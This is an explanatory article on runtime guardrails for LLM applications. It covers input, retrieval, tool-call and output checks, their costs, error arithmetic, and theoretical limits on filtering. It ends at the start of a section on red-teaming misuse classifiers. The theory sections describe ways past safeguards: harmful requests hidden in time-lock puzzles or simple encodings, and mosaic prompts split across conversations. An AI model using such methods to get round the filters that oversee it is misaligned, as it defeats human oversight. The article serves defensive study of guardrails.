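# Real-time guardrails for production LLM applications: data quality, observability gaps and the limits of filtering

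## What a runtime guardrail does

A runtime guardrail is a check that runs while an application built on a large language model (LLM) is serving a user. It can block, change or reroute the model's inputs or outputs. Developers put guardrails around chatbots, search assistants and software agents because a model's general training does not specify what a particular business wants from it. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) gives the example of a bank's customer-service agent that, without guardrails, might explain check fraud or help a customer bake a chocolate cake. Fraud advice is harmful in any application, but general safety training does not cover the cake recipe, which is only out of place at a bank.

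A guardrail checks content without changing the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the simplest version, which takes a piece of content (the user's prompt, the model's response, or the numbers it computes internally) and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a stock refusal replaces the answer. The paper studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model or its filters to allow what they should block. Under its definition, a jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes the harmful answer and the guardrail lets it through. Commercial products offer more outcomes than "allow" and "block", and several places to put the check.

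### One request from start to finish

For example, a customer using the assistant on an online shop's website might type in her name and email address, ask it to cancel order 123, and ask whether the shop will refund the delivery fee.

Her message goes through an input check before it reaches the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, lists the usual jobs of such a check: screening for harmful content and jailbreaks, keeping the conversation on topic, and masking personal data. With masking, the shop's model receives a placeholder instead of the email address. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents (models that act through software tools), describes two ways to run a check. A blocking check finishes before the main model starts, so the model does no work on a rejected message. A parallel check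 runs alongside the model, which is quicker but wastes the model's work if the message is rejected.

Developers must also choose how much of the conversation an input check covers. Checking one message at a time can miss a harmful request spread over several turns. But according to IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, the company's Granite Guardian filter uses the whole chat history, so every message after a flagged one also fails. A customer who swore once about a late parcel might have to open a new chat to get help.

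To answer the question about the delivery fee, the assistant searches the shop's help pages and adds the best matches to the prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches documents when a question arrives and the model uses them to answer. A retrieval check can drop a passage that has nothing to do with refunds, or one that carries a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the application reads that the model then follows. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that can check retrieved text without generating a reply. NVIDIA calls input and output checks the most common types, which suggests that many applications pass retrieved text to the model without checking it.

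While the model processes the assembled prompt, a check can read its internal states. Other controls steer the conversation. NVIDIA's "dialog rails", for example, can make it follow a set order of steps, so the shop could require the customer's identity to be confirmed before any discussion of orders.

To cancel an order, the model writes a request to run a tool, here `cancel_order` with 123 as its argument, and the surrounding software runs it. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* places one check between the request and the run, and another between the tool's result and the model. The check before the run is the last chance to prevent the cancellation. The check on the result can keep another customer's address, or an injected instruction, out of the model's next prompt. But when several agents work in a chain, OpenAI's input checks run only for the first agent and its output checks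 only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither would check a cancellation ordered by an agent in the middle. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

The last check, on the draft reply, can search for leaked personal data and compare the sentence about delivery fees with the help page. That comparison tests groundedness, meaning whether the documents supplied to the model support the answer, not whether the answer is true. An output check has more information to use than a check on the question alone. Wang and colleagues ran a guard model named WildGuard on harmless questions that look harmful. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of them when given only the question, and fewer than 5% when also given the answer. An output check adds delay because it has to wait for the model to write something.

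### Kinds of check, and what they cost

Checks based on rules and patterns take the least computation. A regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, can find anything shaped like a card number. *Benchmarks*, from the vendor WhyLabs, reports measured times for such rules that round to 0 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. However, these rules catch only what their author anticipated.

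Format validation uses ordinary code to check that the model's output has the right structure before anything else uses it. In OpenAI's sample code, the cancellation tool accepts only a number as the order ID. A call with a sentence in that field fails, but the code can't check whether a number belongs to the order the customer meant.

Small classifiers learn from labelled examples and return a score. WhyLabs measured about 64 milliseconds to score a text's similarity to known jailbreaks and 102 to score its toxicity. TrueFoundry, another vendor, timed a personal-data detector from Microsoft's Azure at 52 milliseconds and OpenAI's moderation service at about 190. These figures come from different machines and texts, so they indicate an order of magnitude but can't be used to rank the classifiers.

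A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as allowed or not allowed under a policy. It handles indirect wording better than a small classifier, but it needs a graphics processor. Most of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested, including guard models, added at most half a second of delay. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, let the fewest attacks succeed on average, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory.

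An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output, usually a general-purpose model with a written instruction such as "rate whether this answer is complete". Developers can set one up in an afternoon because it needs no training data, but it is slow for a live chat. For one of its conversation checks, OpenAI reports a median of 1.5 seconds with gpt-4.1-mini and 7.4 seconds with gpt-5, and 5% of gpt-5's verdicts took more than 12 seconds.

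An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the model that is answering. It adds little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) notes that such probes need access to those internal states and fit only the model they were built for. If a company uses a model through an API, only the model's provider can add a probe.

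Permission checks on tool calls evaluate the requested action, regardless of how the request is worded. Before a refund, for example, they can verify that the order belongs to the signed-in customer and that the amount is below the limit for automatic payment. These checks are useful because nothing written in the chat can change who owns the order, but they do not assess tone or truth. For agents that do authorized security testing, OpenAI recommends comparing the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time window with a written scope, and refusing the action if the reviewer does not respond in time.

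Most deployments stack several of these. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* tested the company's own product. The first layer added about half a second and raised detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%; further layers added little delay and brought detection close to 99%. A vendor's curated test set is likely to favor its product, however. Deployments can also use a cascade, in which a lightweight detector checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more compute.

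In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the company's moderation classifier, which estimates the probability that a text is harmful. In 2023, NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, in which developers program the checks for each stage, and Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses into categories of risk. Later guards read a written policy at run time. OpenAI's open release of this type, gpt-oss-safeguard, came out in October 2025 in versions with 120 and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. The newer model takes the policy and the content together and reasons in text before giving a verdict, so a developer can change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI acknowledges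 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its own launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computation. Llama Guard has reached version 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a variant for streamed text, and NVIDIA listed 0.21.0 as the latest release of NeMo Guardrails at the end of May 2026.

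### What happens after a flag

The most drastic action is to block, which means the user gets only a fixed message. Redaction removes only the offending part. In an example from Guardrails AI, which makes software that validates model output, tags replace a man's name and email address in a sentence. An application can set different actions for different points on the path, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes separate settings for prompts and model responses.

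Some systems repair the text. An input check in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* can rephrase a user's message before the model gets it. Guardrails AI can delete the faulty part of an answer and check the remainder, and if that fails too, ask the model to try again. A retry costs a second generation and the wait that goes with it. A fallback sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. (Vendors also use the word for a canned reply, which is a form of blocking.)

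The system can ask a human to approve actions that have consequences. When OpenAI's sample agent tries to run cancel_order, the software records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, saves the state of the run, and resumes once a person approves or rejects the call. The run can stay paused for hours. If the reviewer rejects the call or an automatic tool check fails, OpenAI's software by default rejects only that call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the customer.

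The mildest response is to log content without blocking it. IBM's *Real-Time Guardrails* uses this response for borderline content, which reaches the user but is flagged for later human review, while clear cases are passed or blocked. Teams also use logging to test new checks. In a shadow deployment, a check runs on real traffic and the system records its decisions without acting on them, so the team can see how often the check would interrupt customers before enforcing it.

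The best response depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do. A mistaken redaction removes a word or two for the customer, but a mistaken block may drive the customer away from the shop. Similarly, missing a cancellation request leads to a phone call, whereas cancelling by mistake loses the order.

### Streaming and partial text

Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If a check needs the complete answer, the product must either hold the text back and make the user wait, or show it and accept that the user may read something the check would have stopped, as Kavumba and colleagues describe. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a setting for each option. By default, Amazon's service holds each chunk of text until it has scanned it. In the asynchronous setting, it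 sends chunks immediately and cuts off the rest when a scan finds a problem. It can't mask personal data in this setting, presumably because the data is already on the screen.

Size of chunk matters as well. For streamed agent output, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the interval between checks at 50 characters unless the developer changes it, and a longer interval means fewer checks and text that arrives in larger lumps. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, release text by the sentence instead. While the user reads one sentence, the guard checks the next and the model writes the one after that. At the end of sentence *i* the guard estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, given the user's question *x*, and blocks if

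p(unsafe | *x*, sentences 1 to *i*) ≥ η,

where η is a threshold that the developer sets.

Checking each chunk while the model writes the next saves a good deal of time. Yu and colleagues replayed answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Overlapping the checks with writing added only the final check's 36 milliseconds, as long as a chunk took longer to write than to check. This was true at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, where a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write. At 320 tokens a second, the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

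Accuracy is harder to maintain when a guard checks an answer in pieces, because a partial answer is ambiguous and sixteen pieces give sixteen chances of a false alarm. Yu and colleagues counted a harmless answer as wrongly flagged if the guard flagged it at any point. On their own test set, in which models reason at length before answering, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 27% of harmless answers and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. SentGuard, which they trained on partial answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% across five test sets.

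StreamGuard, a guard developed by Kavumba and colleagues, predicts whether an unfinished answer is heading toward unsafe content, rather than judging only the text so far. To build its training data, they took a partial answer, had four models write four continuations each, had an automatic judge score all sixteen completed answers between 0 and 1, and used the average as the target. An answer that opens as if to give bomb-making steps therefore scores high before any forbidden detail appears, while a neutral opening such as "The" scores low even if that particular answer later became unsafe. On 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked unsafe sentence and never flagged 4.9%. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by that point and never flagged 7.9%. The test counts a flag at the end of the sentence as on time, so the user may already have read the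 sentence unless the application holds text back.

### Guardrails, online evaluation and observability

Comet's *Guardrails overview*, part of the documentation for the monitoring product Opik, counts a check on live traffic as a guardrail only if it can stop a response. A guardrail runs inline on every request and adds delay. Online evaluation runs after the application has logged the exchange, often on a sample, and never alters what the user saw. It can use slow LLM judges because the user isn't waiting for the result. Comet suggests using evaluation to find which failures matter, then adding guardrails against the ones that must never reach a user.

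Observability is how well a team can tell from recorded data what the whole system did while running and whether it did it well. It relies largely on traces, which are linked records of every step of a request. Opik records each guardrail run in the trace of the request it checked. If the shop's assistant starts promising refunds that do not exist, a guardrail may stop some of those replies, and evaluation may show that the share of unsupported answers has risen. An engineer needs the trace to find the obsolete help page that caused them.

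### Counting errors

Suppose 1,000 messages reach the shop's input check in a day, 20 of them are unacceptable, and the check produces these invented results.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable messages | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable messages | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

- The base rate, how common unacceptable messages are in the traffic, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
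- The false negative rate, the share of unacceptable messages that the check misses, is 2 in 20, or 10%. Many papers give the complement, recall, which here is 90%.
- The false positive rate, the share of acceptable messages that the check wrongly flags, is 49 in 980, or 5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged messages that are truly unacceptable, is 18 in 67, or 27%.

Nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the check wrongly flags only one in twenty acceptable messages, because precision also depends on the share of messages that are unacceptable. If half of the 1,000 messages were unacceptable, the same error rates would give 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. Published comparisons often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also depends on this share. F1 is 41% for the table above and 92% when half the messages are unacceptable.

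The threshold is the score above which a check acts. Raising it gives fewer false alarms and more misses. For quality scores this is reversed, because the check acts on low scores. IBM's tool, for example, blocks an answer when its faithfulness to the retrieved text falls below a limit. Some detectors allow little adjustment. OpenAI tested its conversation check on 4,000 conversations, half of them positive. With gpt-4.1-mini, the default model, precision was 96.8% at a recall of 90%, but it dropped to 50% at a recall of 95%, the same as flagging every conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the check caught nothing. This is probably because the model gives only a few distinct scores, which leaves no setting between the useful one and the useless ones. The larger gpt-4.1 caught every case at the same 1% limit but took about twice as long.

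### Three meanings of data quality

People who work on guardrails use "data quality" for three different things, and a fault in one can hide behind good figures for another.

Guardrails can miss errors in the material an application reads. If a shop's help page still shows last year's refund rules, the assistant can repeat them, and a groundedness check will pass the answer because the page supports it. IBM's tool also scores whether retrieved passages are relevant to the question, but an outdated refund page is still relevant to a question about refunds.

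A guard's performance also depends on the quality of the data used to train and test it. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard twice, changing only the training data. When trained on complete answers alone, it caught 54% of the unsafe answers in one public test set by the end of the first sentence, and adding partial answers raised that to 83%. Test data can also mislead. The shop would learn little about how a guard handles angry messages about parcels by testing it on questions about weapons.

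The remaining meaning concerns the production records that a team uses to judge the guard. The log shows which messages were flagged, which is enough to fill in the bottom row of the table above. To fill in the other rows, someone has to decide which messages were truly unacceptable, including among the 933 that the check let through. Teams that review only flagged messages can calculate precision but learn nothing about misses. In the shop's case, the team would read 67 messages and never see the two unacceptable ones that got past.

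## What theory and arithmetic say about filtering

In the online shop's traffic, 20 messages in every 1,000 were unacceptable, and nearly three in four flags were wrong. Seriously harmful requests to a large public service are probably much rarer, so an even larger share of the same detector's flags would be wrong there. This limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any detector. Other limits come from mathematical proofs, which hold only under assumptions that a deployed system may not meet.

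### Rare requests and false alarms

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 0.1% of them (1,000) are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of those. The filter raises 950 true alarms and misses 50 harmful requests. The number of false alarms depends on what share of the 999,000 harmless requests it flags.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
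| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 950 | 66% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 950 | 90% |

For a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false positive rate *f*,

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When harmful requests are rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so half the flags are correct if *f* is about *br*, which here is 0.095%. With a false positive rate of 1%, catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

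Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records were worth an alarm. Even a detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision would be 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits the usefulness of such a system.

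He also worried that the people who answer alarms would stop trusting them. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. In the example above, reviewing every flag at a minute each would take 182 hours a day at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 24 hours at 0.05%. At the 1% rate, ten of every eleven flags would be mistakes, and reviewers might start clearing flags without reading them.

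Low precision matters a great deal if a flag leads to a serious penalty, such as closing an account, because the service would punish about ten innocent users for each guilty one. It matters less if the filter only blocks requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter refuses one acceptable request in a hundred, however common misuse is.

The traffic that passes almost any filter looks safe, because few requests are harmful to begin with. In the example, about one in 20,000 requests that pass is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 with no filter. A vendor that filtered nothing could therefore truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the traffic is safe.

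A cascade improves precision because its first stage raises the base rate of harmful requests for the second. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first filter passes on 10,940 requests, of which 8.7% are harmful. A second filter with the same error rates, checking only these, flags about 900 harmful requests and 100 acceptable ones, a precision of 90%. However, the two stages together miss nearly 100 harmful requests instead of 50. This calculation assumes that the second filter is as accurate on requests the first wrongly flagged as on any others. If it also flagged half of those acceptable requests, precision would be only 15%.

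### How false alarms add up

Many applications run several checks on each request and stop if any of them objects. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable requests, the share of acceptable requests that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

False positives also accumulate over the steps of an agent's run. If a check wrongly stops 0.5% of acceptable steps, it interrupts 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5% of runs with 20 checked steps, and 39% of runs with 100. To interrupt only 1% of the 20-step runs, the check would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per step.

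These figures change when errors are correlated. If all five checks flag the same acceptable requests, the combined rate stays at 2%, and if no two flag the same one, it is 10%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for false alarms. In an agent's run, correlated errors would probably depend on the task. An agent that tests a company's own security might trigger the check on most days, while one that books meetings never does. The check would stop fewer runs overall, but it would repeatedly stop the same customers' runs.

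Combined checks miss more harmful requests when their misses are correlated. Five independent checks that each miss 20% of harmful requests would together miss 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If they all miss the same requests, the combination still misses 20%, and the last four checks add only delay. Guard models trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same requests, so multiplying their separate miss rates usually underestimates the combined rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends independent input and output filters as part of a broader defense.

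The simplest statistical method for limiting false alarms across several tests is to divide the allowed false positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the combined rate for five checks at or below 2%, each check is allowed 0.4%. The limit holds whether or not the checks' errors are correlated, but the stricter thresholds make each check miss more real problems. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detecting false statements by language models as a hypothesis test and applies methods from this branch of statistics.

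### Filters that run faster than the model

A filter could in principle avoid the arithmetic problem by making almost no errors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fast filter outside the model can't always do this, however well its developers train it. A revised version appeared in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

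The theoretical analysis covers a model that answers some harmful prompts and a filter that accepts or rejects each prompt before the model receives it. While training the filter, its developers can send the model any prompts they like. Once deployed, the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal states, which makes it a "black-box" filter. It must accept innocent prompts with high probability, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

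The main assumption is that the filter runs much faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), if the model runs for *t* steps, the filter gets *t*^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if the model takes a trillion steps and ε is 1/2, the filter gets a million.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computation. In their version, the maker multiplies two large primes *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and sets the solution to

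*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which is the result of squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping the remainder after division by *n* each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. The maker, who knows *p* and *q*, has a shortcut. She computes *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and raises *r* to the much smaller power *e*. With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and a million squarings, *e* is 16 and the solution is 2¹⁶ mod 33, or 31. (In an example this small, the results of squaring soon repeat, so anyone could guess the solution. Real puzzles use enormous primes.)

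Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that produces harmful output in response to a second source of prompts, which no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the first. The second source hides a harmful request in a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that select the words of an innocent prompt. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the hidden request. A filter that recognized these prompts quickly could also distinguish the puzzles from random noise faster than the proof assumes is possible.

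A separate theorem covers output filters and doesn't assume that the filter is faster than the model. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there exist a second model, with a similar running time, and a measure of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful, the first model's are harmless, and no efficient filter can tell the two apart. They choose the measure of harm along with the second model. An answer counts as harmful if it conceals a puzzle containing a harmful message, and solving that puzzle takes far longer than either the model or the filter runs. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. The theorem is about answers whose harm emerges only later, and their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients.

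Ball and colleagues also extend the result on input filters to some filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. They conclude that no external filter can make a model safe, and that filtering needs computing power comparable to the model's own and access to its weights and architecture.

### How far the result reaches

The theorems prove that such models exist, not that deployed models behave this way. The model in the input theorem checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys whatever it finds. The 2025 version acknowledges that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body such as a regulator, which can't inspect a model's internals, would need a filter that works on every model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. This is a good reply for a regulator, but a company that filters its own chatbot needs a filter only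 for that model, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

They also cite a precedent from cryptography. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. The theft is a reason to take contrived constructions seriously, but it doesn't show how often they turn into real attacks.

The proof may also require a larger gap in speed than real guard models and main models have. Ball and colleagues argue that their assumption is realistic because Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. But a guard model a hundred times smaller than the main model is faster by a fixed factor, whereas the gap between *t*^ε and *t* widens without limit as *t* grows. Whether the proof covers a particular pair of models depends on the strength of the puzzles and the value of ε, and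 the theorem does not establish either for real products.

In a follow-up, Fairoze and colleagues tested a practical version of the idea by disguising requests in simple encodings that commercial models could undo. The requests got past the safeguards of products from Google, DeepSeek and xAI. But Fairoze said in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), "We didn't really use any actual cryptography". The attack shows that some safeguards could not interpret text that the model could. A more capable filter might fix that problem, but the gap described by the theorem would remain for any filter below the speed limit.

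Quanta Magazine also reports that the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which goes further than the theorems. The input theorem does not cover filters about as powerful as the model, and neither theorem covers filters that read the model's internal states. The paper's own conclusion also needs care, because the proofs show only that certain weaker filters fail for some models. They do not show that a filter with comparable computing power and access to the model's internal states would succeed. Because *t* measures running time, they also cannot show how a company should divide its budget between safety and capability.

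Several later papers consider guards with access to a model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss important information because they cannot read the model's internal state. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, monitors that read a model's activations can in many cases be harder to bypass than text-only filters, but neither this claim nor the previous one is a theorem.

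By contrast, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible, so a filter with limited computing power may always let some through. In their experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell as filters were given more attempts but leveled off above zero, even for a filter they call "white-box-inspired". That filter relied on a risk score, answer length and signs of confidence, so its result is weak evidence about probes that read activations. The experiments also identified harm by keywords, and a keyword list that marks some safe answers as harmful would keep the measured rate above zero even with a perfect filter.

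### Deciding what a text means

The time-lock argument applies only when an attacker hides something, but some texts are hard to judge even when nothing is hidden. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form, such as a list of banned words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. It argues that rules about meaning are undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

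Their argument uses Rice's theorem, a result from computer science. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it would ever delete a shop's customer database. For any harmless program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database only if *P* finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, so the checker can't exist. The same reasoning applies to any property of what programs do, unless every program has it or none does.

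Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce texts of limited length. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that a perfect guard is possible for a model that can produce every finite text exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any text breaks the policy. Without such an algorithm, any guard gets infinitely many texts wrong, and one that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones. If texts have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, because a finite table could list the right verdict for each text. The table would be far too long to write, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length.

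The proof also covers text that leads its reader to do harm, but only if the reader carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person reads a chatbot's answer that way, so undecidability is a poor explanation for a filter's mistakes in most conversation. Ambiguous language or weak training data is a more likely cause.

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, and this one applies to texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to rewrite its answer in a reversible code, which preserves the meaning for anyone who can decode it. Any harmless-looking text could therefore be the coded form of a harmful one. A filter that judges by meaning alone, without information about which codes the user knows, must permit everything or forbid everything. The argument assumes that the model applies the code correctly and that the user can reverse it. It also allows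 any code, including one so specific that the code itself contains most of the harmful information. Ball and colleagues note that their construction needs no such shared secret, since anyone willing to take the time can solve a time-lock puzzle.

Harmless parts can also combine into a harmful whole. Someone who knows how a malicious program fits together can request each component in a separate conversation, because each one has ordinary uses. A guard that classified every answer correctly would still allow them all. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "mosaic prompts" and conclude that filtering needs to be combined with ordinary security measures, such as access controls and user monitoring. Checking an account's whole history would make this harder to do, unless the user spread the requests over several accounts. The method helps experts more than beginners because the user must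 already know the overall design.

Some policies can be enforced exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an output check for known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense tested eventually failed. The check compares text with a fixed list, so a prompt cannot change the rule it applies. That rule, "do not print these strings", is narrower than "do not reveal the secret", because a paraphrase can reveal the secret without printing it.

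Actions are easier to control than the text that leads to them. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. The shop can't always tell from an agent's code whether the agent will ever run `cancel_order`, but it can intercept the call. If the harm is in the content of a file the agent writes, however, the monitor faces the original difficulty of judging text.

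### When hallucination detection is possible

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines what information a detector would need to learn from. In its framework, the true statements form an unknown set *K*, which belongs to a known list of candidate sets, and the model can produce a set of statements *G*. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce a particular statement. After each step, it guesses whether *G* contains anything false. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

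Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could work out *K* from the same examples. Mark Gold posed that learning problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin found the condition for solving it in 1980. Her condition is that every candidate set must contain a finite sample, called a tell-tale, that no smaller candidate inside the set fully contains.

Suppose *K* is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and the model produces every whole number. An adversary can hold back one number until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, then reveal it and hold back another. If the detector keeps guessing "hallucinates", every number eventually appears and the detector has been wrong infinitely often. If it stops making that guess, the adversary never reveals the number it is holding back, and the detector stays wrong. No amount of computing power helps,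 because true examples alone can't show whether a missing statement is false or just hasn't come up yet.

Detection is possible for some collections. If each candidate is the set of multiples of some number, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right one. Karbasi and colleagues write that their theorem rules out detection for this collection. This seems to be a mistake, since the number itself is a tell-tale. But the condition is demanding, and *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that it fails for the collection of all regular languages, the sets of texts that simple pattern rules can describe.

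Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. In the example above, a single "false" label on the missing number settles the question. They take the theorem as theoretical support for training on expert feedback, though it puts no limit on how many labels the detector might need.

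Later theorems relax Gold's problem in other ways. A learner allowed two guesses can solve the example with one missing number by guessing "all numbers" and "all except the first one I haven't seen". *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives a harder collection where two guesses still fail. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues that also gives the learner a record of the computation that accepts each example, which makes much broader classes of languages learnable. These results concern identifying *K* under changed rules, so the equivalence with hallucination detection doesn't automatically carry over.

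The framework leaves out prompts and classifies a model by whether it ever produces a false statement, so one error in a trillion counts the same as constant error. A guardrail instead checks one answer at a time and can be useful while making mistakes. A groundedness check also has the source documents, which the detector in the theorem lacks. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the task easier, so a negative result should carry over to real systems. This is plausible for detecting whether a model ever errs, but it doesn't follow that a detector must do badly on typical answers, and working detectors need to be tested on those.

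### Proofs and measured error rates

A filter can score 99.9% on a test without contradicting any of these theorems. Amer and colleagues show that a guard's average error can be arbitrarily close to zero even when its policy is undecidable. Whatever mix of texts a model produces, some finite set of texts accounts for nearly all of its output. A guard that passed only the permitted texts in that set would never let a forbidden text through, and making the set larger would make wrongly blocked texts as rare as desired. Nobody knows how to build this guard, but because it exists in principle, undecidability alone can't explain a measured error rate of 1% or 10%.

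Proofs about one particular filter can be more informative. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal verification to guardrail classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The method identifies regions of a classifier's internal representation space that correspond to harmful content, then tries to prove that the classifier flags everything in them. Every classifier tested provably failed to flag some points in these regions. However, those points may not correspond to sentences that someone could write, and the proofs don't show how often real traffic would land on them.

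A test can't establish a guarantee either. If a filter stops all of 15,000 randomly chosen attacks, its true miss rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000, at 95% confidence. The check for known secret strings is guaranteed by its code to catch every exact match, but the only evidence for a guard model with the same perfect score is the test, which covers only attacks like the ones in it.

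Attackers also adapt their requests to the filter. Amer and colleagues put a lower bound of *ασλ* on the resulting expected loss per request, where *α* is the probability that the request comes from an attacker, *σ* is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* is the smallest loss from such an output. In the million-request example, *α* is 0.1% if every harmful request comes from an attacker, and *σ* is 5% if the model answers whatever the filter lets through, which gives 50 successful attacks a day.

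If each attacker tries 20 different wordings, and each wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, *σ* rises to 64% with the same filter. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing requirements of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and adversary. For this service, a 5% limit on misses would apply only to attackers who try once, so the requirement would need a separate figure for those who keep trying.

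## Red-team tests of misuse classifiers built by AI labs

Companies usually test a filter against persistent attackers by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to try to defeat it. AI labs red-team misuse classifiers, which are detectors built to stop one class of dangerous help, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the figures below come from the companies that built the classifiers, and those companies also chose the questions, the rewards and the definition of success.

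### The first Constitutional Classifiers

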